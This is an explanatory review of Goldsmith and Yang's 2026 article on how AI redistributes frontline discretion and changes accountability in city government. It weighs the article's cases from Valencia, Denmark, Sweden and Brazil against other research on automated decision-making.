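# Goldsmith and Yang on AI, Discretion and Accountability in City Government

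## The paper and the trade-off it starts from

City governments act largely through employees who deal with residents face to face, such as restaurant inspectors, benefits caseworkers and police officers. These employees have discretion to decide what a general rule requires in a particular case, and their superiors and the public want a way to check those decisions. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2026), an article by Stephen Goldsmith and Juncheng "Tony" Yang in the journal *Urban Governance*, is about how artificial intelligence affects both the discretion and the checks on it. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI redistributes this discretion within a city government instead of removing it. In their view, a city that manages the change well can give frontline workers more room for judgment while holding them more closely to account.

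Goldsmith approaches the subject from a manager's perspective. He was a district attorney in Indiana from 1979 to 1990, then mayor of Indianapolis, and later deputy mayor of New York under Michael Bloomberg. He now teaches urban policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and directs Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard program that encourages local governments to adopt data projects. Yang, who trained in architecture and urbanism, is a doctoral candidate at the Harvard Graduate School of Design and a researcher in the same program. Data-Smart City Solutions, which exists to promote the kind of tools the paper discusses, published the first two versions. Only the later journal version was peer reviewed.

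The article is a conceptual argument based on the public administration literature. Goldsmith and Yang collected no data of their own. They illustrate their argument with cases that other researchers had already studied, including the handling of social-assistance claims in two Swedish municipalities. Such cases can show that an effect has occurred somewhere, but not how often it occurs or whether another city buying similar software should expect it.

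### Discretion and accountability

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, gave the classic definition of discretion in 1969. Under it, officials have discretion wherever the effective limits on their power leave them a choice among courses of action, including inaction. An inspector who notices a violation and writes nothing down has therefore made a decision, usually without leaving a record of it.

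The political scientist Michael Lipsky applied the idea to employees at the bottom of the hierarchy. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he called public employees who apply policy to people directly "street-level bureaucrats" and treated their choices as a normal part of the job, since no rulebook anticipates every situation they meet. In *Data Discretion*, Gordon, Harlow and colleagues summarize Lipsky as arguing that those who carry out rules on the street often have to adapt them to local context. Goldsmith and Yang (2024) build on Lipsky's account of discretion in *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*, the working paper that grew into the journal article, but limit it to choices within a permitted range by an employee who is trying to solve the problem as training and the rules intend. They consider it an abuse of discretion when an employee decides unlawfully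 or unethically, or resists a policy out of disagreement with its goal.

Goldsmith and Yang draw on Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a supervisor, an audit office or a court. The actor has to explain and justify their actions, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Goldsmith puts it more plainly in a 2026 interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, calling accountability the democratic counterweight to discretion, an obligation to explain decisions to supervisors, elected officials and the public.

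A complaint from Queens illustrates both ideas. As deputy mayor, Goldsmith met five times a week with small groups of community representatives and asked how city government could serve their neighborhoods better. One restaurant owner shouted that health inspectors had fined him for leaving his mozzarella out of the refrigerator while he was making pizzas. Goldsmith retells the episode in an article presenting the paper to a general audience, published on 29 April 2026 in Vital City, a New York publication on city policy.

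An inspector in that kitchen might write the fine, give a warning, explain how to keep the cheese cold between pizzas, or do nothing. If the health code permits more than one of these, the inspector has discretion. The inspector is accountable if a supervisor, an auditor or the owner can later ask for the reasons behind the choice and expect an answer.

The anecdote has too little detail to support the use Goldsmith makes of it. Cities require refrigeration because warm food can make customers ill, but the anecdote omits how long the cheese had been out, how warm the kitchen was and whether the owner had done this before. In the better outcome he describes in Vital City, Goldsmith supposes that the inspector sees from the records that this is a first lapse in an otherwise clean kitchen, and issues a warning with advice on how to meet the purpose of the rule. The fine would seem reasonable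 if the inspector found a record of repeated lapses instead.

### Why the two seem to conflict

Suppose two restaurants commit the same violation, but one has a spotless history and the other has a long list of citations. An inspector with discretion warns the first and fines the second. Both decisions may be right, but an auditor cannot tell from the outcomes alone whether the difference reflects judgment, favoritism or a bribe. Discretion also complicates performance reviews, because a manager who compares inspectors by the number of fines they write assumes they all apply the same standard, which is not true when inspectors tailor their decisions to each case.

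City governments rarely have time for an auditor to read the reasons behind each decision, since a supervisor may be responsible for dozens of field workers and could in the past review only a small sample of their cases. A faster approach is to write a rule under which the violation alone determines the penalty. Anyone can then check compliance quickly, and an inspector has less room to do a friend a favor.

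Rules cause problems in the cases they fit badly. Goldsmith's meetings produced other examples besides the mozzarella. Residents asked for longer walk signals so that older people could cross a wide street safely, but the traffic engineering manual stood in the way. They also complained of shoddy construction in a neighborhood park, which Goldsmith attributes to procurement rules that required the city to take the lowest bid. Goldsmith and Yang add that convoluted procedures slow agencies down and erode public trust, and that staff who can't adapt a policy to the person in front of them can become less willing to carry it out at all.

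Discretion is a constitutional problem as well as an administrative one. In the liberal model of separated powers, one body makes the law and another enforces it, so an official who enforces it selectively is to some extent making law without a mandate. The working paper cites two well-known responses from American political science. In 1987, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast described how legislatures use administrative procedures to tie agencies to the outcomes legislators want, which narrows discretion in advance. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz had earlier drawn attention to oversight that relies on citizens to raise the alarm when an agency goes wrong, so that legislators don't have to monitor it constantly. This approach leaves agencies more discretion but depends on somebody noticing its misuse, and it is closer to what Goldsmith and Yang propose.

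Goldsmith traces the problem to Progressive-era reformers, who responded to the corruption of Tammany Hall, the political machine that long dominated New York, by adding rules and compliance requirements that remain in force. *Artificial Intelligence, Actual Integrity*, an article he co-wrote for the same publication, describes the trade-off simply as governments accepting slower, less responsive service in exchange for red tape they hope will guard against corruption. Unions then wrote further limits into labor contracts to protect workers from abusive supervisors. Goldsmith treats both the rules and the contracts as sources of rigidity, but they restrain different people. Anti-corruption rules limit what inspectors may do, while contract clauses often limit what managers may ask of them, so a city that loosened those clauses would give managers more discretion.

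Goldsmith and Yang describe discretion and accountability as a trade-off curve, along which a government can have more of one only by giving up some of the other. They ask the reader to imagine the curve, which has no units and no data behind it. The conflict may be less general than the curve implies. On Bovens's definition the two ideas are compatible and even depend on each other, since an official who had no choice has little to justify beyond having followed the rule. Much of the conflict comes from the cost of reviewing individual decisions, and a technology that lowers that cost should reduce the conflict, which is the opening Goldsmith and Yang see for AI. Another part of the conflict would remain even if review were free and perfect. A business owner who was fined may still object that his neighbor got a warning, however well the inspector documented the reasons, and business owners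 value knowing in advance what a violation will cost them.

### Formal and felt discretion

The health code may have required the inspector in Queens to issue the fine. If so, the inspector lacked formal discretion, which is the room for choice that rules and job descriptions grant. Or the code may have allowed a warning, but the inspector issued the fine because superiors saw warnings as soft. In that case, the inspector had formal discretion but little felt discretion, which is the room for choice that workers believe they have.

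Researchers who study technology in frontline work have often examined perceived discretion, typically by asking workers how much freedom they think they have. In the abstract of the 2026 article, Goldsmith and Yang call that focus too narrow and say they look instead at rule-based discretion across the whole system of government. This choice suits their thesis because if judgment moves from an inspector to a manager or a software designer, a survey of inspectors will show only the inspectors' loss.

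It also has a drawback, because the two kinds of discretion can diverge in exactly the circumstances that AI creates. A caseworker may keep full legal authority to override a computer's recommendation but never use it, for fear of having to defend the override later. The work has then changed completely, even though formal discretion has not. Goldsmith's examples are not purely about formal discretion either. He writes that residents' requests ran into "rigid interpretations" of city rules, but officials choose such interpretations, perhaps under pressure, when the text might have allowed more. Some of the rigidity he wants to cure may therefore come from habit and fear, which better records could relieve or just as easily make worse.

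### From working paper to journal article

Goldsmith and Yang released the working paper on 26 February 2024 and presented the same argument that year in a conference abstract, *Expanding Government's Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*. They dated its successor 26 September 2024 on SSRN, an online repository for research papers, and published it through Data-Smart City Solutions in October (Goldsmith and Yang, 2024) under the title that the journal article still carries. Preprint versions came out in February, April and November 2025, and *Urban Governance* accepted the article on 21 February 2026. Harvard's page for the article describes it as a revised and peer-reviewed version of the original paper, which understates the revision. The evidence, the framework and one central conclusion all changed between versions, so anyone who cites "the Goldsmith and Yang paper" needs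 to specify which one.

The working paper relies mostly on imagined uses. For example, an AI tool might find the relevant passages in a long regulation, or a supervisor might compare an inspector's decisions by neighborhood, weather or time of day. The table of published cases, which lists what each technology did and what happened to its users' discretion, first appears in the April 2025 preprint, more than a year after the argument it illustrates. Goldsmith and Yang therefore added the cases to support a position they already held. That is a legitimate way to build a conceptual paper, but it gives readers some reason to check how well each case fits.

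The treatment of accountability changed before the paper reached the journal. In the working paper, Goldsmith and Yang adopted Bovens's distinction between accountability as a virtue and accountability as a mechanism. As a virtue, it means that an official follows good norms, and AI helps by supplying guidance at the moment of decision. As a mechanism, it is the relationship between an actor and the forum the actor answers to, and AI helps by giving the forum better records. A Harvard Kennedy School summary shows that by the autumn of 2024 the paper instead divided accountability into political, professional and participatory kinds, and the journal version keeps this division. The new scheme sorts accountability by the audience an official answers to, which makes the argument easier to test, since one can check whether supervisors, colleagues or citizens gained the power to question a decision.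 Accountability as a virtue needs no audience, so an official who received excellent guidance from a machine could count as accountable in that sense without anyone checking.

Goldsmith and Yang use "accountable discretion" to mean judgment that stays open to review. The later abstracts, from October 2024 and 2026, present the concept as the paper's own, but the working paper credits it to *The Responsive City*, a 2014 book by Goldsmith and Susan Crawford. Goldsmith was thus arguing for data-driven discretion several years before generative AI, and the paper adds AI as a stronger means to the same end.

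The largest reversal is on whether cities must reorganize to use AI. The working paper ended with a promise of breakthroughs across agencies and sectors "without the necessity of organizational, structural changes". One of the journal article's five guiding principles is to reform civil-service frameworks and union agreements, on the ground that existing job classifications and work rules keep cities from reassigning duties as AI requires. Goldsmith now puts the point more strongly. He told the Harvard Kennedy School he worries that many cities treat AI as something to procure, when the harder task is to transform the organization.

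The later position fits the decision to study formal discretion better. If discretion is what rules and job descriptions grant, software cannot expand it. Where the health code requires a fine regardless of a kitchen's history, a tablet that shows the inspector a clean record is of little use until someone amends the code. The revision also makes the promised gains slower and less certain. As Goldsmith acknowledges in Vital City, state and local statutes govern civil-service procedures, decades of litigation have made those procedures more rigid, and union leaders will need persuading.

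## The claim that AI moves discretion instead of removing it

The article's central thesis is that AI changes who exercises discretion in city government. As Goldsmith told the Harvard Kennedy School, "discretion doesn't disappear. It moves." Some authority goes up to supervisors, some goes into the design of the technical system, and some stays with frontline workers, who handle context and exceptions. If software ranks restaurants by risk, for example, the people who chose the ranking formula have already settled part of what an inspector used to decide. This can happen without any change to the city's health code or job classifications.

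### Curtailment and enablement

Scholars were arguing about computers and frontline judgment long before generative AI. In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described a shift from street-level bureaucracy to "screen-level" and "system-level" bureaucracy. Putri and Syahrina (2026) explain in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a review of 21 empirical studies, that officials in a screen-level bureaucracy still decide, but the software tightly limits their choices. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software produces most decisions, and discretion belongs to the people who design it and code its rules.

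Goldsmith and Yang count Bovens and Zouridis among the scholars who expected computers to curtail discretion, since automation leaves frontline staff with less to judge. But Bovens and Zouridis also described where that discretion went, so the idea that technology redistributes discretion is at least as old as Bovens and Zouridis's article. Goldsmith and Yang add a more hopeful view, in which frontline workers keep the most important judgments and managers and citizens also gain influence.

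Other scholars held that computers enable discretion by giving officials better information. Goldsmith and Yang cite research by Busch and colleagues, who found that public employees still regard discretion as indispensable after they adopt digital tools. They also cite a 2007 Dutch study of subsidy allocation, in which Jorna and Wagenaar found that monitoring software recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they involved. A manager reading those records could have thought a social worker was routinely applying a rule when the worker had made a judgment call.

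The two camps are partly describing different things, since curtailment is about how many options an official has and enablement is mostly about how well the official chooses among them. A single system can narrow the options and improve the choice. Putri and Syahrina add a third possibility, continuation, in which workers carry on much as before by adjusting, ignoring or working around the system's recommendations. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes something similar with earlier digital tools, several of which became part of existing frontline practice without deeper changes in how agencies behaved.

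Goldsmith and Yang conclude from this literature that AI's effect depends on the task. They expect it to reduce discretion in routine work and to improve decisions in complex cases.

### The argument for redistribution

Their own argument runs in three steps:

1. AI takes over routine and repetitive tasks, such as checking applications against fixed criteria.
2. What an algorithm produces, such as a score or an alert, leads to no action until a person has interpreted it.
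3. Human judgment therefore moves to exceptional cases, to the interpretation of outputs and to the supervision of the system.

An analogy with older bureaucracies supports the argument. The French sociologist Michel Crozier argued in 1964 that rigid rules push discretion into the areas they leave uncertain. In the tobacco factories he studied, machine breakdowns were almost the only events that rules could not settle in advance, which gave unusual power to the maintenance workers who repaired the machines. Pääkkönen and colleagues applied the idea to algorithms in 2020, in cases including the allocation of housing to homeless people. According to *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021), Pääkkönen and colleagues concluded that the algorithms redistributed discretionary power to places where people find it hard to predict or control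 the results of an action.

The analogy is a better explanation of why discretion survives than of who ends up with it. The rules in Crozier's factories constrained the production workers and gave the maintenance crew more power. A caseworker could likewise lose discretion to a data analyst, as the thesis predicts. Goldsmith and Yang therefore need separate evidence for their promise that frontline workers will have more freedom.

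Whether a person has to interpret the output also depends on how an agency sets up its software. Putri and Syahrina use A. K. Boos's typology, in which an algorithm can prepare information for an official, suggest a decision that the official must approve, carry out decisions unless someone intervenes, or replace the official. Goldsmith and Yang's second step holds for software that prepares or suggests, but it fails where a decision takes effect because nobody stopped it. Putri and Syahrina report that in Estonia's unemployment insurance fund, the law is so strict that it leaves nothing to interpret when a decision is made, and all the discretion lies with those who write the legislation.

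Calling the Estonian arrangement redistribution, as someone still could, hides a loss of discretion over individual cases. Writing a rule for every future applicant is different from considering one applicant's circumstances. If nobody considers those circumstances, nobody exercises discretion over that case, however much went into the rule.

### The three cases

Goldsmith and Yang illustrate the thesis with three systems. In their account, people stayed in charge of the important judgments in each one. The original studies support this to varying degrees.

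SALER is an early-warning system that the regional government of Valencia, in Spain, built to detect fraud and other irregularities in contracts and subsidies. According to the European Commission's *SALER Rapid Alert System*, about a dozen inspectors and five IT employees defined its queries based on previously discovered irregularities. One query looks for a supplier that appears in several contracts for the same project, which may mean that someone split a large contract to avoid stricter procedures. The inspectorate investigates each alert and may find a mistake, a bad practice or a possible crime. It refers possible crimes to the police and prosecutors.

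Criado, Valero and Villodre based their 2020 study of SALER on official documents and six interviews, with one politician, two developers and three inspectors. The inspectors treated an alert as a reason to investigate. One interviewee said that if half of a department's contracts had a final price below the bid price, the inspectors would examine the contracts and the procedure before drawing any conclusion. The inspectors felt that the system left their autonomy intact. This fits Goldsmith and Yang's argument well, since people judge what the software finds.

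However, as Criado and colleagues point out, the inspectors are not typical street-level bureaucrats, because they oversee other officials and have little direct contact with citizens. The interviewees said that staff in other departments had feared SALER as a "watchdog" or "big brother", and attributed this fear to a misunderstanding of its purpose. Criado and colleagues interviewed nobody from those departments, so their study gives only a secondhand account of the staff being monitored, who had more discretion to lose than the inspectors.

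Goldsmith and Yang also describe SALER in two incompatible ways. When discussing risks, they write that inspectors struggled to interpret the model's logic and were uncertain about responsibility. Later, when discussing supervision, they call its outputs auditable and explainable. Criado and colleagues' findings support the second description. Their interviewees all agreed that people could understand the results, and a developer said the tool simply applied rules. The closest they came to a complaint was a warning that more complicated queries might eventually require expert knowledge of administrative procedure. The developer also thought the code would be easy to audit, although nobody had yet audited it.

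The Danish case concerns job placement, where the national labor-market agency had introduced a tool that predicts which newly unemployed people are at risk of long-term unemployment. Flügge and colleagues held a workshop in the fall of 2019 with about 35 caseworkers from different public services. They then interviewed five caseworkers who specialized in job placement, conducted four telephone interviews and spent nine hours observing. The caseworkers saw value in AI that could help them make a case to management for extra resources, or to an unemployed person for a particular program.

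Goldsmith and Yang present the study by Flügge and colleagues as an example of AI in practice, in which caseworkers consult the scores during counseling sessions and the software handles simple tasks, leaving them the harder ones. But Flügge and colleagues set out to learn how caseworkers thought AI could help them, including through tools they did not yet have. The researchers also observed that caseworkers struggled to understand the unemployment prediction, and that its usefulness was unclear to both caseworkers and clients. The study is therefore better evidence of what caseworkers want from AI than of how a working system shifted their discretion.

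The clearest gains come from Sweden. In *Automated decision-making, discretion and public values*, Ranerup and Svensson (2023) studied how the municipalities of Mölndal and Malmö handle social assistance. According to Goldsmith and Yang, software in Mölndal did routine eligibility assessments so that caseworkers could concentrate on clients, and in Malmö it freed time for more frequent follow-up meetings. Caseworkers still made the final decision when application data conflicted or a client's situation called for judgment. They also worked with IT staff to adjust rules that misclassified applications.

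Swedish research has reached similar conclusions. Svensson's *The Role of Discretion from the Perspective of Social Work Professionalism* drew on interviews with caseworkers and team leaders in five municipalities. It found that automation can free time for meetings with clients and that staff feel their discretion is more secure. Ranerup and Henriksen's *Digital Discretion* (2020) also found a positive effect on discretionary practice, but left the long-term effects and the influence on fair and uniform decisions to future research.

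Putri and Syahrina read the Swedish evidence less favorably. They report that automating social assistance reduced direct contact with citizens, and they describe decisions in Mölndal itself as emerging from linked data flows, away from the front line. Both accounts could be true, but of different offices. Software can save a caseworker an hour, but managers decide whether to use that hour for clients, assign more cases or cut staff.

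### From fixed rules to generative AI

The Swedish municipalities used robotic process automation, which carries out fixed steps and does not learn from data. SALER likewise applied rules that its users helped to write, and only the Danish tool made predictions. None of the three used generative AI, the source of much of Goldsmith and Yang's optimism. They hope it will let staff without technical training question data in ordinary language, refine their questions and test the answers, making their judgments better informed and easier to trace.

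Goldsmith and Yang argue that agencies often combine rule-based tools with AI and that the boundary between the two has blurred. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers distinguish two systems whenever the technical differences between them change the implications for public values, such as accountability. They also find that research in the field often draws broader conclusions than the system under study supports.

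An auditor can read the rule that raised an alert in Valencia's SALER system, but has no comparable rule to read when a large language model advises a caseworker to refuse a claim. The inspectors were comfortable with SALER partly because they had written its questions, which no city employee can do for a general-purpose chatbot. Rystrøm and colleagues also put agentic systems in a separate category. Such systems can act on their own outputs, which weakens the assumption that a person always decides whether to act on them.

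For generative AI, Goldsmith and Yang rely on research about its users in general. Boulus-Rødje and colleagues (2024) describe people who learn a system's limits, and their own assumptions, through repeated exchanges with it. Law and Varanasi (2025) found that workers in several sectors had become responsible for verifying or overriding what the AI produced. This is a kind of redistribution, but a worker can acquire the duty to check a draft without any new authority to decide a case.

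### The power to override

In Goldsmith and Yang's three cases, workers could reject the software's suggestions. This shows at most that they kept a power they already had. Valencian inspectors could investigate suspicious contracts before SALER, and they still can, with better information about where to start.

Officials may also have the power to override a system but rarely use it. Putri and Syahrina report that caseworkers in Poland's public employment service overrode the profiling system in fewer than 4% of cases. The low rate does not by itself prove that they felt pressure, since they may have agreed with most of the results. There is stronger evidence of pressure in the Swedish employment service, where officials formally make the final decision but face strong restrictions on departing from the system's recommendation. They described themselves as operators of the system.

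Discretion and accountability can still conflict when officials use AI, because having to justify overriding the software can discourage them from doing it. Criado and colleagues mention a legal scholar's proposal to make Valencia's inspectors justify their discretionary decisions in relation to the algorithm's result, especially when they depart from it. The written reasons would help anyone reviewing a decision, but having to write them would also make agreeing with the software the easier choice for a busy inspector.

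Some researchers have found workers more independent than the Polish figure suggests. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline staff and found that they most often combined the algorithm's output with their own judgment. Less often they ignored the tool, and they rarely just deferred to it. But interviews depend on how people see their own work, and a worker can think carefully about each recommendation and still accept nearly all of them.

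Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) avoided that weakness in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* by analyzing verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded risk scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. This fits Crozier's idea, because a middling score gives little guidance and so leaves the most to human judgment.

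Keeping people involved does not guarantee better judgment. Putri and Syahrina describe a system that prepares case files for judges. Paralegals correctly identified the judges' decisions 67% of the time without the system and only 48% with it. Putri and Syahrina still class discretion in the courts as partly enabled, because judges hear the appeals and make the final decision. "Enabled" here means only that human judgment still shapes the outcome, whereas Goldsmith and Yang hope that AI will also inform that judgment.

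### Hidden judgment and other costs

Workers who lose discretion in one place may recover it somewhere harder to see. Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin studied how police and criminal courts responded to predictive algorithms, and found that professionals resisted them by obscuring data and dragging their feet. Goldsmith and Yang first cite this as a risk, because discretion that moves out of sight escapes accountability. In their guidance on human oversight, they cite the same study as describing professionals who delayed or disregarded algorithmic advice, or recorded alternative reasons for their decisions. They say this resistance helps maintain professional discretion and encourages organizations to learn.

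The two readings are compatible only if one distinguishes open disagreement from concealment. A court official who records why she rejected a score gives a supervisor something to review, unlike one who quietly corrupts the data. Goldsmith and Yang's idea of accountable discretion covers only the recorded disagreement, but in their second discussion they also praise delay and selective disregard.

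Putri and Syahrina describe a starker example of concealment in US child welfare, where 80% of practitioners said an assessment algorithm contradicted their expertise. Some caseworkers manipulated the scores they entered to raise payments to foster families. Their judgment had moved to data entry, where it looked like a record of facts.

Goldsmith and Yang concede other drawbacks. Citing Flügge and colleagues, they report that caseworkers said predictive scores encouraged a focus on "easier" clients over those with greater needs, and they point to a similar finding in research on Swiss employment agencies. If an agency rewards quick placements, a score that identifies people likely to find work soon also identifies the clients who will make a caseworker look effective. A workshop and a handful of interviews can reveal this problem but cannot establish how common it is.

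They also warn that heavy reliance on recommendations can devalue experience, so that staff focus more on correct procedure than on fairness or empathy. This concession matters for their thesis because, if AI takes over the simple cases, new caseworkers lose the work that would have taught them to handle the difficult ones. The judgment that Goldsmith and Yang want to reserve for people may then weaken over time.

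### Where the discretion goes

Putri and Syahrina provide the broadest check on the thesis, because their 21 studies include none of the three behind Goldsmith and Yang's cases. They agree that automation redistributes discretion, but in the two sectors that account for 17 of the studies, they classify its effect on front-line discretion as curtailment.

| Sector | Studies | Effect on discretion |
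|---|---|---|
| Social welfare and public health | 13 | Curtailed |
| Labor market | 4 | Curtailed, most strongly |
| Administration, such as permits and licenses | 2 | Enabled, with partial curtailment |
| Courts | 1 | Enabled, with partial curtailment |
| Policing | 1 | Continued much as before |

Putri and Syahrina attribute the differences mainly to how standardized the decisions were before automation. Employment services already sorted people into categories, which made the sorting easy to automate. The case closest to Goldsmith's city inspectors is a Dutch system for detecting illegal rentals. It assigns risk scores, and officials use the score, their intuition and the law to decide whether to investigate. This is roughly the arrangement Goldsmith and Yang recommend, although the developers' choices influence which cases officials consider first.

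The designers of the Polish system added criteria that were not in the legislation, including a person's motives for registering and willingness to relocate or commute long distances. Discretion had moved from caseworkers to the designers, who were making policy without a legal basis. Anyone who worries that officials with discretion make law without a mandate has more reason to object to this than to a caseworker's occasional leniency, because the added criteria affect everyone the system profiles.

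Putri and Syahrina's review is limited to open-access articles in English from one database, and most of the cases are European. The policing result comes from a single study of AI systems that advise decision-makers in Dutch national security, and they also list that study under social welfare. They could not systematically compare types of software, or new systems with established ones.

A system's effect on discretion may depend heavily on its age. Portuguese employment counselors kept most of their discretion, but their tool was immature, poorly integrated into their work and reliant on data from 2009 and 2010. SALER was also at an early stage when its inspectors reported that they felt as free as before. Criado and colleagues expected its results to carry more weight in decisions as its use spread.

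## Three kinds of accountability and what AI does to each

The more officials rely on software, the more a resident who objects to a decision needs to know who will answer for it. Goldsmith and Yang distinguish algorithmic accountability from accountable AI use. The first is about whether an AI system works transparently and ethically. The second is about whether the officials who rely on the system can still explain and justify their decisions.

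Under Bovens's definition, software itself cannot be accountable because it cannot face consequences. Asking whether a system is accountable therefore means asking whether the people who built, bought or run it can explain how it works and must fix it when it fails. Many AI systems are too opaque to explain directly. Goldsmith and Yang report that scholars have therefore looked to institutional measures: outside oversight, criteria for what counts as an explanation, hearings, and penalties for those who don't comply.

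A city can have transparent rules without careful human review, and vice versa. It might publish every rule in a simple benefits program while its caseworkers approve the results without reading them. Or a conscientious caseworker might document each refusal but be unable to justify it because her only reason is a score that nobody can interpret.

### Who asks the questions

The article's discussion of accountability is mostly about officials. It uses political accountability to mean that frontline workers answer to their supervisors. Professional accountability means that they answer to their peers and to the standards of their profession, and participatory accountability means that they answer to the citizens their agency serves or regulates. The inspector in Queens might have to explain the mozzarella fine to a manager, to other inspectors or to the restaurant owner, and each would probably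 ask something different.

Goldsmith and Yang credit this division to Hupe and Hill (2007), who argue in *Street-level bureaucracy and public accountability* that frontline workers act within a network of relationships. Thomann, Hupe and Sager (2017) extended the scheme in *Serving Many Masters* and called its parts state, profession and society. "State" is a clearer label than "political", which many readers will take to mean accountability to voters. Bovens, for example, uses "political" for the chain that runs from voters through elected representatives to senior officials.

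The difference matters because supervisors and voters may want different things. If a mayor told inspectors to go easy on a donor's restaurants, software that helped managers enforce the order would increase political accountability in Goldsmith and Yang's sense without helping voters find out about the favor.

### Supervisors

Software that inspectors or police officers use on the job records what they do, and supervisors can search those records for patterns. Goldsmith told the Harvard Kennedy School that a system could flag an inspector who consistently gives warnings where others issue fines, or enforcement that correlates suspiciously with race or geography. Such a pattern gives a supervisor reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove misconduct, since the inspector may cover cleaner restaurants.

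The main example comes from Brazil's Environmental Military Police, whose officers moved from face-to-face policing to "screen" policing, guided by data analysis and GPS tools. In Goldsmith and Yang's account, commanders could watch patrols move, read logs of interventions and check in real time whether officers followed protocol. Officers said the dashboards led them to pay more attention to what the system measured, such as how often they patrolled or how close they were to an incident, and less to their own reading of the situation. An officer who waited for hours at a river landing that poachers use could look idle on such measures.

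In the underlying study, *Technology 3.0*, Frisch Aviram, Correa and Oliviera (2024) examined a narrower subject, how officers perceived the change when they moved from the Military Police to its environmental counterpart. They conclude that the move "reduces burnout and limited discretion", which could mean either that officers felt less constrained or that the technology limited their discretion. The environmental police may also do different work, which could explain the fall in burnout instead of the screens. The findings concern how much discretion officers felt they had, which Goldsmith and Yang consider too narrow a focus. Officers' perceptions cannot show whether commanders questioned more decisions or caught more misconduct.

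Better evidence that monitoring changes behavior comes from body cameras, though they are not AI. Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Technology*, report a 2018 experiment in Brazil in which cameras cut police use of force by 61.2%. Adverse interactions, including arrests and handcuffing, fell by 47.0%. Records also improved, as the rate of incomplete reports fell by 5.9% and officers reported 69% more domestic violence.

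Records such as camera footage do little for accountability unless a superior wants to look at them, and the superior may need monitoring too. *How body worn cameras affect the use of gunshots stop and searches* describes a randomized trial in Rocinha, Brazil's largest favela, and links officers' limited use of the cameras to institutional and administrative problems in Rio de Janeiro's military police. According to Scientia's *Police Body Worn Cameras in Rio's Favelas*, only 35% of officers said that anyone supervised their camera use, and only 9% received a warning for not complying. Unit commanders believed that cameras would stop officers from doing their jobs. But when the researchers randomly gave cameras to supervisors, policing activity by the officers under them rose by 300%.

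Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) make a similar point about AI agents in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. They argue that seeing what an agent does leads to accountability only if somebody oversees it continuously. The six German officials they interviewed described staff with heavy workloads who saw overseeing imperfect tools as one more burden. Goldsmith's supervisor, who can search every inspector's record, still needs time to follow up on what the search finds.

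Goldsmith and Yang concede that closer monitoring can narrow professional judgment and make officers distrust the technology. This is a serious problem for their thesis, because a manager can penalize an inspector for giving a warning using the same log the inspector would use to defend it. Goldsmith told the Harvard Kennedy School that AI oversight cannot become surveillance, but the Brazilian dashboards, as he and Yang describe them, are hard to distinguish from surveillance.

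### Peers

Professional accountability might act as a check on managers, since a social worker's profession may have standards her employer finds inconvenient. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI can support those standards by giving workers quick recommendations that fit each case, which reduces personal bias and variation between workers. They also expect well-designed tools to help staff keep learning, though the report they cite for this is about schoolteachers. Their main example is again the two Swedish municipalities, where they say standardized online applications and automated workflows made decisions more consistent and reduced errors.

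Less variation in decisions is good when the differences come from bias or carelessness, but it is not the same as accountability to peers. Colleagues hold a caseworker to account when they ask why she decided as she did and judge her answer by professional standards. If everyone accepts the same software recommendation, colleagues may see no disagreement to prompt them to ask, and a mistake in the software will recur in every office that uses it.

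Goldsmith and Yang also argue that AI can strengthen professional accountability by aligning daily practice with an organization's goals. This alignment mainly serves the employer, so it belongs with political accountability. As they acknowledge, managers' demands for efficiency can conflict with a practitioner's commitment to clients.

Goldsmith and Yang's table of cases includes a better example. They write that Danish job-placement caseworkers discussed borderline cases together to calibrate how they interpreted the software's scores. If so, the scores gave colleagues a common starting point for questioning one another, but Goldsmith and Yang don't mention this practice when they discuss professional accountability.

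Goldsmith and Yang discuss workers' resistance to AI. Workers may reject a tool that seems opaque or rigid, or that managers imposed without involving them in its design. Sometimes they are exercising professional accountability, as when a social worker refuses to act on a score she could not explain to her client, and at other times they are protecting a habit. Their colleagues can tell the difference only if they know how the tool reached its result and why the worker rejected it, so an opaque tool weakens professional accountability even when workers successfully resist it.

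### Citizens

Residents usually know less about an agency's rules than its staff do, and Goldsmith and Yang think conversational AI can narrow the gap. A chatbot can explain administrative language in plain words and answer questions at any hour. Community organizations could also use AI to search public data, compare how a city treats different neighborhoods and confront its agencies with the results.

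Chatbots are common. Goldsmith and Yang cite *Artificial intelligence for the public sector* (van Noordt and Misuraca, 2022), which reviewed 250 cases of AI in European public administration and found that 57 were chatbots or virtual assistants, more than any other type. That count is now old, and a year later Murko, Umek and Aristovnik (2023) used a European Commission survey of 686 cases. More than 90% of the 57 were for delivering services, which is little evidence of whether citizens could challenge a decision. OECD figures that Goldsmith and Yang quote elsewhere show a similar emphasis, with 67% of member countries using AI to improve services and only 30% using it for policymaking.

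In Norway, the municipal chatbot Kommune-Kari gives residents information about local services at any hour. Citing *The impact of chatbots on public service provision* (2024), an interview study by Larsen and Følstad, Goldsmith and Yang describe how municipal staff analyze anonymized chat logs to find recurring problems and improve their processes. The logs are useful feedback, but staff decide which problems to fix, and a resident who asked about a late payment may never learn that anyone read the question.

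Other Norwegian research suggests that residents mostly want practical help from such chatbots. *User Interactions With a Municipality Chatbot*, an analysis of 2,663 conversations from six municipalities, describes most messages as brief and practical and classifies 68% of the chatbot's responses as relevant. Interviews with 15 users in *Chatbots as Part of Digital Government Service Provision* suggest that people may value a chatbot for its availability and for help in finding the right service. However, Bratteteig, Verne and Svanes Oskarsen (2024) argue in *Innbyggernes møte med en digitalisert offentlig forvaltning* that self-service moves administrative work onto citizens, who may lack the skills to do it. Residents can take on this work without gaining any say over officials' decisions.

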